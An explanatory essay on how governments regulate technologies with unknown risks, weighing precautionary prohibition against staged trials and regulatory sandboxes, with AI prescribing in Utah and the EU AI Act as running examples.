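# Regulating a new technology whose risks are unknown: staged trials or precautionary prohibition

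## Deciding before the harms are known

Regulating a new technology means deciding whether, where and on what terms people may make, sell or use something with little or no history of use. Regulators need evidence of harm or safety to write sensible rules, but much of that evidence appears only once people use the technology. A government can prohibit a new medicine, driverless car, genetically engineered mosquito or AI system until its makers show that it is safe, allow limited trials that widen as evidence comes in, or permit it and correct any harm afterwards. One country will often use all three approaches at once for different technologies, with strict prior approval for drugs and hardly any for phone apps.

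AI prescribing is a useful example because several American states are now deciding whether to allow it. A new, untried system might question a patient, check the medical record and send a prescription to the pharmacy without a doctor's involvement. It might reach people who now wait weeks for an appointment or go without. It might also renew a blood thinner for someone who has developed a stomach ulcer since the last check-up, a danger that a family physician raises in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines and medical devices in the United States, had authorised no AI chatbot when the article appeared. Someone therefore has to change or waive a rule before the system can treat its first patient, without data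 from its use on patients.

U.S. lawmakers have taken different approaches to AI in medicine. In California, only a licensed natural person may practise medicine (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). From January 2027, a new state law will also bar clinics and hospitals from letting AI perform licensed clinical work on its own, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. Utah has begun to allow such systems under physician review that loosens in stages (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services outright. A bill in Congress from early 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorises it and the FDA approves it (ABC News, *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs*, 2025).

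### Known odds, unknown odds and surprises

The harms of a technology can be unknown in several different ways. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, distinguishes them by whether anyone can list the possible outcomes and whether anyone can assign probabilities to them.

A situation is one of risk when people can name the possible outcomes and estimate their odds. For example, doctors have prescribed the older blood thinners for decades and know roughly how many patients in a thousand will bleed. A situation is one of uncertainty when people can name the outcomes but have no sound basis for the odds. Stirling traces this strict sense of the word to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes about a century ago. Anyone can foresee that a prescribing system will sometimes miss a dangerous drug interaction, but no one knows whether it will do so once in a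 hundred prescriptions or once in a hundred thousand, because there are no prescriptions to count.

Other harms have not occurred to anyone, a condition Stirling calls ignorance. Stirling's examples include the thinning of the ozone layer and BSE, or mad cow disease. In both cases experts had not foreseen the mechanism, so they could not have assigned it a probability. Chlorofluorocarbons, which were used as refrigerants, had been considered unusually safe because they neither burn nor readily poison people. A regulator could have tested them for flammability and toxicity for years without learning that they damage the ozone layer.

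Stirling also describes ambiguity, in which people disagree about what counts as harm even when they agree on what happened. More data would not resolve this disagreement. If patients with automatic renewals see a doctor half as often, some will call that a saving and others a loss of care.

These distinctions affect what a regulator can usefully do. Under risk, a regulator can multiply each harm by its probability and compare the total with the benefits. Stirling holds that doing the same under uncertainty or ignorance means pretending to know more than one does. The economist Kaivanto (2025), however, allows in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that a single, very spread-out probability distribution can represent scientific uncertainty. That seems workable for missed drug interactions, where the form of the question is at least known. It is much harder to see what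 the distribution would cover when nobody has listed the harm. A study designed to measure a particular harm may miss an unlisted one altogether, so broad monitoring, use under varied conditions and a way of backing out are more helpful.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A new technology's harms come to light eventually, but by then the technology is harder to control. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still control it but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

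*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, traces the shortage of knowledge at the start to two causes. Early technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only as people build them into products, deploy them at scale and make them part of economic and social life. More research at the start would not fill the whole gap, because some of the missing facts do not exist yet. With AI prescribing, for example, researchers cannot observe how patients will describe their symptoms after learning what gets them a prescription until there is a system for those patients to use.

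The later loss of control comes from what Collingridge called entrenchment. By then a technology is "often so much part of the whole economics and social fabric", in a passage that Adam Thierer, an advocate of light regulation, quotes on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018). Suppose AI prescribing has run for ten years. Clinics have hired fewer doctors, pharmacies have rebuilt their software around it, and some towns have no other prescriber. A regulator who now discovers a serious fault can shut the system down quickly, but there are too few doctors to take over. For policy purposes, adoption has become irreversible, because undoing it is impossible or possible only at great cost.

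Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. According to Genus and Stirling, he treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs that this cost would be high, and he found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A prescribing program scores low on most of these. It would become entrenched because people and institutions had reorganised around it, which is harder to see in financial accounts.

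Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to repair, keeping alternatives available, and avoiding decisions that cannot be taken in small steps. Critics have found his division into an early and a late phase too neat. Genus and Stirling cite the argument that technology and society shape each other throughout, and that people can still settle much about a technology's function midway through its development. That argument makes the dilemma less severe but does not remove it.

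The same problem has resurfaced in AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma": waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm, while acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. The 2025 report also raised the possibility that early measures would prove unnecessary. Rules, like technologies, become entrenched, which is easy to miss in Collingridge's formulation. Firms build compliance departments around a rule, professions come to depend on the protection it gives them, and a bad rule can then remain in force despite evidence against it.

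### Two ways of being wrong

A regulator who decides early can err by prohibiting a technology that would have done more good than harm, or by approving one that does more harm than good. Kaivanto calls these errors mistaken red-lighting and mistaken green-lighting, and analyses the choice with signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a real signal, such as a radar echo, from noise.

As an invented example, suppose every proposed technology receives a safety score from the available tests. Beneficial technologies score higher on average than harmful ones, but the tests are crude and the scores overlap. Both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages one standard deviation apart. The regulator can choose only the pass mark. The table compares a mark halfway between the two averages with a strict mark half a standard deviation above the average for beneficial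 technologies.

| | Technology does more good than harm | Technology does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator prohibits** | Mistaken prohibition: 31% at the halfway mark, 69% at the strict mark | Correct: 69% at the halfway mark, 93% at the strict mark |
| **Regulator allows** | Correct: 69% at the halfway mark, 31% at the strict mark | Mistaken approval: 31% at the halfway mark, 7% at the strict mark |

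Moving to the strict mark cuts mistaken approvals from 31% to 7% of the harmful technologies, but raises mistaken prohibitions from 31% to 69% of the beneficial ones. No choice of pass mark lowers both errors, but better tests can. If more research pulls the averages three standard deviations apart, a mark halfway between them holds each error to about 7%. Signal detection theorists call the distance between the averages discriminability. When it is zero, Kaivanto notes, the evidence has no bearing on the decision, which depends only on which error one expects to cause the greater loss.

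A simple formula can compare the expected losses from prohibiting and allowing a technology. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is harmful on balance, *H* the net loss if it is harmful and people use it, and *B* the net benefit if it is good. Prohibiting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*, and allowing it has an expected loss of *pH*. Allowing it has the smaller expected loss when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the possible loss is nine times the possible benefit, the cut-off is 10%. The formula is hard to apply to new technologies because under uncertainty nobody has a reliable *p*, and under ignorance nobody has a reliable *H* either. Kaivanto's fuller model adds a middle zone, where the expected losses from the two errors are not too unequal and the best policy is to wait and monitor.

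Regulators can resolve the trade-off by gathering evidence, but doing so risks one error or the other on a smaller scale. A year of laboratory study keeps patients from using a system that may be good, and a trial exposes some patients to one that may be bad.

The victims are not equally easy to find. A patient who bleeds after an AI system renewed the wrong drug has a name, a hospital record and perhaps a lawyer. Someone who has a stroke because the blood-pressure tablets ran out before an appointment came free looks like any other stroke patient, and no coroner will write "prohibition of AI prescribing" on the certificate. Statisticians may be able to estimate how many such people there are, though seldom which ones they are. An official who worries about blame has more to fear from mistaken approval, whatever the true totals. (This is a tendency and no more. If an approved product slightly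 raises the rate of a common illness, its victims are just as anonymous.)

### From prohibition to permission

The possible responses differ in how much use they allow before the evidence is in, which makes them points on a scale.

Precautionary prohibition, the most restrictive approach, bans making, releasing or using a technology because nobody has shown it to be safe. Supporters usually justify it by the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm can justify restricting an activity before anyone has proved the harm. Only the stronger versions of the principle require a ban. Supporters of a ban must assume either that evidence of safety can come from somewhere other than general use, or that the possible harm is bad enough to justify waiting even if little is learned. They must also assume that people can manage without the technology in the meantime and that the ban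 will remain effective.

A staged trial is a middle course between prohibition and unrestricted use. The regulator permits use but limits it by people, place, time or function, and widens it only when the trial meets a condition known as a gate. A stopping rule, fixed in advance, defines the results that would halt the trial. Staging depends on harms appearing while the trial is small, on the first few hundred users' outcomes being a fair guide to those of the next million, and on someone stopping the trial when the rule requires it. Where human reviewers provide the safeguard, it also depends on their catching the machine's errors, which they may not do. The Medical Board of California quotes Assembly member Bonta, who wrote the state's new law, citing a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they worked with a systematically biased model.

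The drug trial is the familiar model of staging. After laboratory and animal tests, a phase 1 trial gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, mainly to find a tolerable dose and the most common side effects. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or the existing treatment, usually in several hundred to a few thousand patients. The regulator decides on general sale only after these phases. Monitoring then continues, often under the name phase 4, because some harms are too rare or too slow to appear earlier. At each step, the results so far must justify exposing more people. The model suits drugs partly because the molecule stays the same from phase 1 to phase 3, whereas software can change from month to month.

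The most permissive approach lets people use the technology without asking first and leaves courts, regulators and competitors to deal with the damage. Thierer calls this permissionless innovation and says, as Kaivanto quotes him, that problems, "if any develop, can be addressed later". This assumes that people will notice the harms and trace them to their source, that they will correct them before the technology becomes entrenched, and that money or a redesign can repair most of the damage.

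Many policies fall between a ban and unrestricted sale. Stirling stresses that a precautionary measure may be a licence, a label, a containment rule, a monitoring duty or a compensation scheme, and need not be a ban. A government can prohibit sale but allow research, or permit sale but require the maker to report every injury.

### What the choice turns on

The choice between a trial and a ban depends largely on how people can learn about the harm in question. Some harms can be discovered through research and the passage of time without wider use, while others can be discovered only through use. If a ban is in force, it matters whether anyone is producing the evidence needed to lift it. If a trial is running, it matters how rare or slow a harm it could detect at its present size, and whether the regulator learns from it or mainly the firm does.

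If a trial has bad results, can the technology be withdrawn? A state can switch off a prescribing program, but it cannot recall mosquitoes once they have bred. Can the trial stay within its limits, and can people go back to doing without the technology once they rely on it? Who bears the losses in the meantime: the patients who wait, the patients who are harmed, the company, or people who had no say in the decision?

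## The case for prohibiting until safety is shown

The precautionary principle, the usual justification for banning an untested technology, developed in West German environmental policy in the 1970s. Officials there faced acid rain and a polluted North Sea, and could seldom trace specific damage to a specific source. They claimed the authority to act on reasonable suspicion under the name *Vorsorge*, roughly "foresight" or "taking care in advance".

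The idea spread into treaties and declarations, and its wording changed as it did. Kaivanto counts more than twenty definitions. The best known is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. In 1998 a group of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists wrote a stricter definition at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, explained how it would apply the principle in a communication in 2000. The strictest wording that Kaivanto compares comes from Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, who testified to a U.S. Senate committee in 2002.

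| Version | When it applies | What should happen | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage threatens, and the science is uncertain | Governments may not use the uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures | No rule |
| Wingspread, 1998 | An activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect | Precautionary measures, with no mention of their cost | The activity's proponent carries the burden of proof, to no stated standard |
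| European Commission, 2000 | A preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern | Proportionate measures, open to revision, after a look at the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting | The maker, where the law requires approval before sale, as for medicines and pesticides; elsewhere it depends on the case |
| Blackwelder, 2002 | An activity carries a risk of significant damage, and its nature or likelihood is uncertain | Prevention of the activity | The proponent must show that the damage will not occur |

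Principle 15 rules out one excuse for delay, but a government can still justify doing nothing by arguing that the threat is minor or that the remedy costs too much. The Wingspread group dropped the threshold of seriousness and the reference to cost, and moved the burden of proof to whoever wants to go ahead. Moving the burden matters most when there is little evidence, because the side that bears it loses if neither side can prove its case.

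A state following Principle 15 could restrict an AI prescribing system before it had harmed anyone, but could also let it run. The Wingspread statement would require the company to make a case for the system's safety first. Blackwelder's wording would probably keep the system from ever starting, since no amount of testing shows that a harm will not occur. Kaivanto points out that this standard is higher than the one American courts use to convict criminals.

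*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), quotes an earlier and stronger version of the precautionary principle from the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982. Under the charter, activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. A ban needs a strong version like this one, so supporters of prohibition have to justify moving the burden of proof.

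### Irreversible harm and the ruin argument

One argument for prohibition is that the effects of a mistaken release can last longer than those of a mistaken ban. A government can lift a ban when better evidence arrives, but it may be unable to recall a persistent chemical or an organism that spreads by itself. Suppose that either mistake lowers a country's welfare by one unit a year, and that the government discovers its error after ten years. Either mistake has then caused a loss of ten units, but lifting the ban stops further losses, while a release that can't be reversed keeps causing them. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". The argument is strongest for lasting damage to things that everybody shares. It is weaker when the effects fall on individuals, because a ban can also do irreversible harm if a patient dies waiting for a banned treatment.

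Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, apply this reasoning to the most extreme case, a loss that cannot be recovered. They call this ruin, a term from the mathematics of gambling and insurance. A gambler who has lost everything cannot bet again to win it back, and a species' extinction is just as permanent. They argue that a small risk of ruin may look acceptable once, but taking it repeatedly makes ruin almost certain.

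Their example is a one in ten thousand risk of ruin from each exposure. If the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is 0.9999ⁿ, so the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. Although the risk from each exposure stays the same, the chance of ruin rises to about 9.5% after 1,000 exposures, 50% after roughly 6,900, 63% after 10,000, and more than 99% after 50,000.

Taleb and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis does not work for risks of ruin. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, so a loss that lasts forever is infinite, and so is the expected loss at any probability above zero. In the earlier formula, an infinite loss *H* pushes the cut-off, *B*/(*B* + *H*), to zero, so no finite benefit can justify any risk of ruin. Regulators also cannot wait for evidence, because by the time it arrived the ruin would have happened. The people proposing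 the activity should therefore have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. Doubts about the science strengthen the case for caution, because an unreliable model leaves more room for extreme outcomes.

They would apply the ban only to technologies whose harm could spread through a whole system. They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary risk management, because they think the harm from an accident would be local, and they also exempt vaccines. They would ban genetically modified crops because they think the plants could spread beyond control. This limit also lets them answer the objection that consistent precaution would stop anyone from ever crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else.

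The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the risk staying the same from one exposure to the next. If people learned enough from each exposure to halve the risk of the next, the total chance of ruin would never exceed two in ten thousand. The total also depends on the number of exposures. Ten releases at one in ten thousand each carry a combined risk of about 0.1%, which may be far too high when humanity's survival is at stake but is far from certain ruin.

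Treating ruin as an infinite loss creates a larger problem, because a ban might block a vaccine or energy source that would have averted some other catastrophe. Both options then carry a tiny chance of infinite loss, and comparing their expected losses can't show which is better. Taleb and colleagues treat nature's own risks as practically zero because life has survived some three billion years of them, but that does not cover dangers people have already created. Kaivanto objects that infinite losses violate the continuity axiom of decision theory. Under this axiom, roughly, a small enough chance of the worst outcome is worth accepting for some gain, as when people risk a fatal crash to drive to a concert. It is not obvious that humanity should treat extinction the way a driver treats a crash, and the ruin argument is most persuasive when extinction is at stake. It is much weaker for AI prescribing,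 where the worst outcomes are grave but bounded.

### Who has the evidence and who profits

A more ordinary reason for moving the burden of proof is that developers usually know more about a product than regulators do, and earn money only if they release it. In 1995, Judge Weeramantry dissented when the International Court of Justice refused New Zealand's request to reopen its case against French nuclear testing. Druzin and colleagues explain that he thought it logical to reverse the burden because the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic had already placed a similar burden on states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea, requiring them to report scientific studies showing that dumping would do no harm. Taleb and colleagues complain that executives in biotechnology have financial reasons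 to watch quarterly earnings, while later generations would suffer from their errors.

A firm can gain by not looking for harm if critics have to prove it, whereas a firm that has to prove safety needs studies before it can sell its product. It then has an incentive to design studies that come out well, and Kaivanto notes that researchers who are not independent may game the evidence and leave it less informative. Regulators can reduce this problem by dividing the burden of proof. Stirling distinguishes between the strength of evidence required, the duty to persuade, and the duty to pay for the analysis. For example, a company could pay for a trial of its prescribing system while a university hospital runs the trial and publishes the results.

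### Steering innovation

Stirling defends precaution for a political reason. Innovation can take different paths, and restricting one technology helps its rivals. Limits on nuclear power favour renewable energy, and limits on genetically modified crops favour conventional breeding guided by genetic markers. Someone always influences which path innovation takes, and established interests are best placed to do so because they can get regulators to adopt their view of which dangers count. Stirling finds self-serving interpretations of uncertainty in the histories of lead in petrol, tobacco, asbestos and many pesticides.

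A risk assessment that reduces everything to one probability can hide such choices inside a technical result. A precautionary appraisal, as Stirling describes it, would compare alternative technologies, examine the claimed benefits as closely as the risks, and draw on people outside the specialist disciplines. The public could then argue openly about which direction to take. This takes time and money, so Stirling would screen proposals first and reserve the full process for those that need it.

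This is a better argument for a wide-ranging review than for a ban. Prohibiting one technology does not guarantee that a better one will be developed, and an established industry can use precaution to keep out a newcomer. Stirling acknowledges that governments may have invoked the precautionary principle to protect national industries from foreign competition. The remedy, on this view, is to apply the principle to every option, including carrying on as before. For example, a health service that leaves patients waiting for months would face the same scrutiny as an AI system that might shorten the wait.

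### Asbestos and the record of early warnings

Supporters of precaution also appeal to history. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two collections of case studies on hazards that governments were slow to control. The first, from 2001, contained 14 cases. Officials had ignored early warnings in some cases and "loud and late" warnings in others, according to edie's news report on the collection, *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

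Asbestos is the main example. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was damaging workers' health. In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths among workers at a textile factory. British investigators found in 1930 that about two-thirds of the longest-serving workers they examined had scarred lungs, and dust controls followed in parts of the industry. The epidemiologist Richard Doll established the link with lung cancer in 1955. By 1960 doctors in South Africa had linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that can appear decades after exposure. Britain banned the last type of asbestos still in use in 1999, a century after Deane's warning, and the European Union ordered a general ban that same year, to take effect by 2005. One Dutch estimate is that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

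These dates are damning, but only some of them support prohibition until safety is shown. For most of the century officials had evidence of harm and failed to act on it, so ordinary regulation based on that evidence could have saved many of the victims. A strong precautionary rule would have added protection beyond ordinary regulation in roughly the first thirty years, when there were warnings but few systematic studies. The rule would also have had to stay in force for a long time, because a short study would have missed a cancer that takes decades to develop.

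A collection of disasters cannot show how often early warnings are wrong. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner (2013) reviewed 88 cases that critics had presented as needless alarms. They judged that only four were clear examples of regulation against a danger that did not exist. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists had not settled the question, or no regulation had followed.

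This is a useful check on the critics' lists, but it doesn't establish an error rate for precaution, because the 88 cases were not a random sample and some of the unsettled ones may prove to be false alarms. Such a list would also be unlikely to include a useful product that nobody developed because of a precautionary rule.

The four include the American government's response to swine flu in 1976. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people as a precaution against an epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

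### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this kind of problem into a general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A strong principle that rules out any step that might cause serious harm also rules out bans that might do so, and ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between" (quoted in Druzin et al.). For example, prohibiting AI prescribing will leave some patients without their blood-pressure tablets, but permitting it will result in some getting the wrong ones. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, partly because they mistakenly believe that nature is benign.

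The replacement of chlorofluorocarbons illustrates the difficulty. Kaivanto describes substitutes that did little or no damage to ozone, but some were toxic to laboratory animals. Some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration and its health benefits in poorer countries. The substitutes could also add to global warming. These problems do not make the phase-out a mistake, but regulators can judge it only by comparing the dangers of keeping chlorofluorocarbons with the dangers of replacing them, which they cannot do under a rule that considers only one of the two.

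A defender of the Wingspread statement could answer that a ban is not an "activity", so the burden of proof falls only on people who want to do something new. This reading gives a definite answer, but it treats the harm from lacking a technology as less important than the harm from having it, which is the point in dispute.

### Weaker and narrower principles

Many defenders have instead accepted a weaker version of the precautionary principle, such as Principle 15. This version lets regulators weigh the costs of a measure, so they can choose between two risky options. But it no longer requires them to prohibit a technology until its makers show that it is safe, and they have to justify choosing a ban over milder measures.

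Another answer to the objection is to keep a strong rule but apply it only to catastrophes, as Taleb and colleagues do. Sunstein partly agrees. Druzin and colleagues report that his *Laws of Fear* contains an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Under this principle, regulators would allow a large margin of safety and require less evidence that the harm is likely, but would still look for the least costly way to prevent it. The objection still applies if allowing and prohibiting a technology could each lead to catastrophe, but that should happen less often than an ordinary conflict between risks.

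Kaivanto tries to reconcile weak precaution with its supposed opposite, the innovation principle, which a European industry forum has promoted since 2013. In its weak form, this principle requires regulators to assess fully how a proposed rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto takes this to mean that they must account for the losses from mistaken prohibition, much as weak precaution requires them to account for the losses from mistaken approval. A careful regulator does both, and so can follow both principles at once. The calculation favours restricting the technology if mistaken approval has by far the larger expected loss, and permitting it if mistaken prohibition does. In either case, it favours acting without waiting for more research. The strong versions cannot be combined in this way, because their supporters hold that one thing, such as an ecosystem or technical progress, must never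 be traded for anything else.

The two weak principles seem compatible, but a regulator who accepts both still has to estimate how serious each error would be. Kaivanto expects interest groups to contest those estimates heavily. Where the public has stopped trusting the science, each group relies on its own view of which error would be worse. How serious each error would be also depends on the measure, so nobody can say whether precaution is justified without specifying the ban, licence or limit.

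### A legal duty to regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues apply precaution to the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They do not claim that this is likely. They argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because experts disagree about the danger and the loss would be irreversible. To support this, they first argue that precaution has become a general principle of law that applies beyond the environment, citing treaties and rulings on chemicals, food safety and public health.

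They also appeal to the right to life. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, interpreted this right as requiring states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. States must also protect people from threats created by private companies, which develop much of the most advanced AI. A government that left those developers unregulated could therefore breach its obligations before any disaster occurred.

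Several authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite weaken the legal case for precaution. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. In 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution by name, but for environmental dangers such as climate change, so extending that endorsement to AI requires an argument by analogy.

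Druzin and colleagues want developers to have to prove safety before release, but they accept that this reading does not yet have enough international support. Their case for a duty to assess and supervise is stronger, since the European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. They don't specify what form AI regulation should take, so their argument could be cited both by campaigners for a ban on superintelligence and by a government that only licensed AI developers and inspected their work.

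## The case for staged trials, and how the law sets them up

A government that supervises a new technology instead of banning it must decide how many people may use it before anyone knows whether it is safe. Supporters of staged trials would start with a few. If the technology proves harmful, only those few are harmed, and their experience provides evidence that a ban cannot produce and a laboratory often cannot either.

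AI systems can pass their developer's tests and then do worse in ordinary use, according to *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a survey of AI sandboxes by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A prescribing program might do well on complete test records but worse with patients who forget to mention a medicine or have half their records at another hospital. An unrestricted launch would also reveal such problems, probably sooner than a staged trial would. But nobody would be required to collect the results, and there might be few similar patients treated without the program for comparison.

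An invented example shows how much the information from a trial can be worth. Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of being harmful on balance. If everyone used it, a harmful version would cause a net loss of 300 units and a good one would bring a net benefit of 100. Allowing it outright has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20, so a regulator who had to choose at once would prohibit it and get zero. A trial on 1% of the population loses 3 units at worst and 0.2 on average. If the trial correctly identifies both good and harmful technologies 90% of the time, and the regulator acts on the result, the expected value of the later decision is 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 300, or 54.

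Nearly all of that gain comes from the regulator's freedom to act on the result. If the trial were right only 56% of the time, following it would do slightly worse than keeping the ban. A regulator who planned to approve the technology whatever the trial found would be back at about −20, however good the data. This calculation also leaves out the benefits people miss while the trial runs.

The 3-unit cap applies only to harm during the trial. One harmful technology in ten would still pass, and any that then went straight to general use would do the full 300 units of harm. Widening use in steps gives the regulator another chance to catch the mistake, at about 30 units of harm if the next stage covers 10% of the population. The cap also assumes that the harm stays with the people in the trial, which is reasonable for a wrongly renewed prescription but not for an organism that breeds.

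### The parts of a staged trial

The designers of a trial first decide what to limit. Limits on what the technology may do can remove many of the worst errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. The system may not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan. But a trial of renewals reveals little about how well the system would choose a patient's first medicine.

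The trial's designers must also decide what to measure and what to compare it with. Doctronic sends the state monthly reports, which began with basic safety measures and are due to add economic and public health outcomes, including effects on particular groups of patients. The company also analyses cases where its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rates the danger in each. Disagreements are a convenient measure because they appear at once, while a stroke caused by a lapsed prescription may take years, but checking them won't reveal errors that the clinician also makes. Counting errors also can't show whether patients benefited, so a trial needs measures of benefit and a comparison with similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way.

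A gate then makes the next stage depend on a result. For example, a prescribing system might be allowed to act without a doctor's prior approval once doctors had overruled fewer than 5 of its last 1,000 renewals, with no dangerous error among them. A plan that extends the system to more patients after six months, regardless of results, is a timetable rather than a gate. Doctronic's agreement has three phases, and in the first a licensed practitioner must authorise every request.

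The stopping rule needs to be set before any results come in, because people with money or a reputation at stake will usually find a reason to continue. The rule might halt the prescribing trial after one death or three hospital admissions that reviewers trace to the system. Many results will be too poor to justify expanding the trial but not bad enough to stop it, and in those cases it can continue at its present size.

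Somebody also has to judge the results, and the company has both the most data and the strongest interest in a favourable reading. Many large drug trials therefore show the interim results to a committee of outside experts but not to the company's own staff. Utah relies on reports that the company writes, although the state office reviews them and can require changes to the program.

Finally, a trial must end with a decision to approve the technology, order another stage or withdraw it. Withdrawal is easier if patients still have a doctor to go back to. If permission lapses on a set date, the company has to produce evidence to keep it, but if permission continues until someone objects, an overworked agency may never look at the evidence.

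### Guidance, waivers and supervised testing

Governments use the word "sandbox" for several legal tools, so a firm that has been "in the sandbox" may have received anything from legal advice to an exemption from licensing.

In some schemes, the regulator explains how existing law applies to a product but does not exempt the firm from any of it. The French data protection authority, CNIL, runs one such scheme. The Future of Privacy Forum describes CNIL's work with France Travail, the public employment service, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. CNIL recommended standard prompts that ask users to keep personal details to a minimum, and filters that screen out sensitive terms. Guidance like this takes no legal protection away from the public, but it is of little use to a company whose product the law forbids.

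A temporary waiver deals with that problem by lifting or changing a rule for a particular firm for a limited time. AI prescribing generally needs one. A waiver makes the activity legal but does not by itself require anyone to learn from it.

In supervised testing under existing rules, by contrast, the law keeps its general prohibition but includes a permanent route for tests, with conditions that apply to every applicant. For example, a company may not sell an unapproved drug, but it may give the drug to volunteers under a protocol that the authorities have approved. Because the law sets these conditions, the regulator does not have to negotiate basic protections with each firm.

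The scheme that gave sandboxes their name combined these tools. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, announced it in 2015 and opened it in 2016. The regulator could authorise a start-up to serve a limited set of customers, give it individual guidance, or waive some of the rules the regulator had set. Other governments adopted the name but did not always copy the tools. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a 2025 count of more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology, 31 of them national schemes focused on AI. Their test periods run from about three months to two years.

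### Sandboxes and real-world tests under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires each of the 27 member states to provide at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. By May of that year only one state was operating a sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the deadline to 2 August 2027. It also allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, to open an EU-wide sandbox. That sandbox would cover, among others, many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model.

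To enter a national sandbox, a firm agrees with the authority on a plan that sets the objectives, conditions, methods and timetable. The authority then gives guidance, supervises any tests and writes an exit report. The firm can later use this report as evidence that it complies with the Act, and inspectors must take it "positively into account" (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, which reproduces the amended article).

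The AI Act's requirements still apply in the sandbox, but a firm that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fine for breaking them. It remains liable for damage to others. Germany's federal network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, emphasizes guidance. Its *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes the purpose as settling new legal questions so that a system complies with the law before it reaches the market.

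National authorities can suspend a test, or end a firm's participation, if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk. Article 57 also requires them to use their discretion to support innovation, so the officials who would have to stop a test also have a duty to support it.

The publication rules are a weakness. Each authority must publish an annual report, or an abstract of it, with incidents and lessons. The detail about individual projects is in the exit reports, which become public only if both the firm and the authority agree. Even the Commission needs the firm's agreement to read one. Firms have most reason to refuse after a test that went badly, and those are the tests other regulators would most like to read about.

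The Commission must also write common rules for setting up, running and supervising every sandbox under the Act (EDPS, 2026). It consulted on a draft in December 2025, and the rules were still in draft in March 2026, when the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection watchdog for the EU's own institutions, commented on them. The Regulatory Review reports that the draft would allow only AI systems not yet on the market into the sandboxes.

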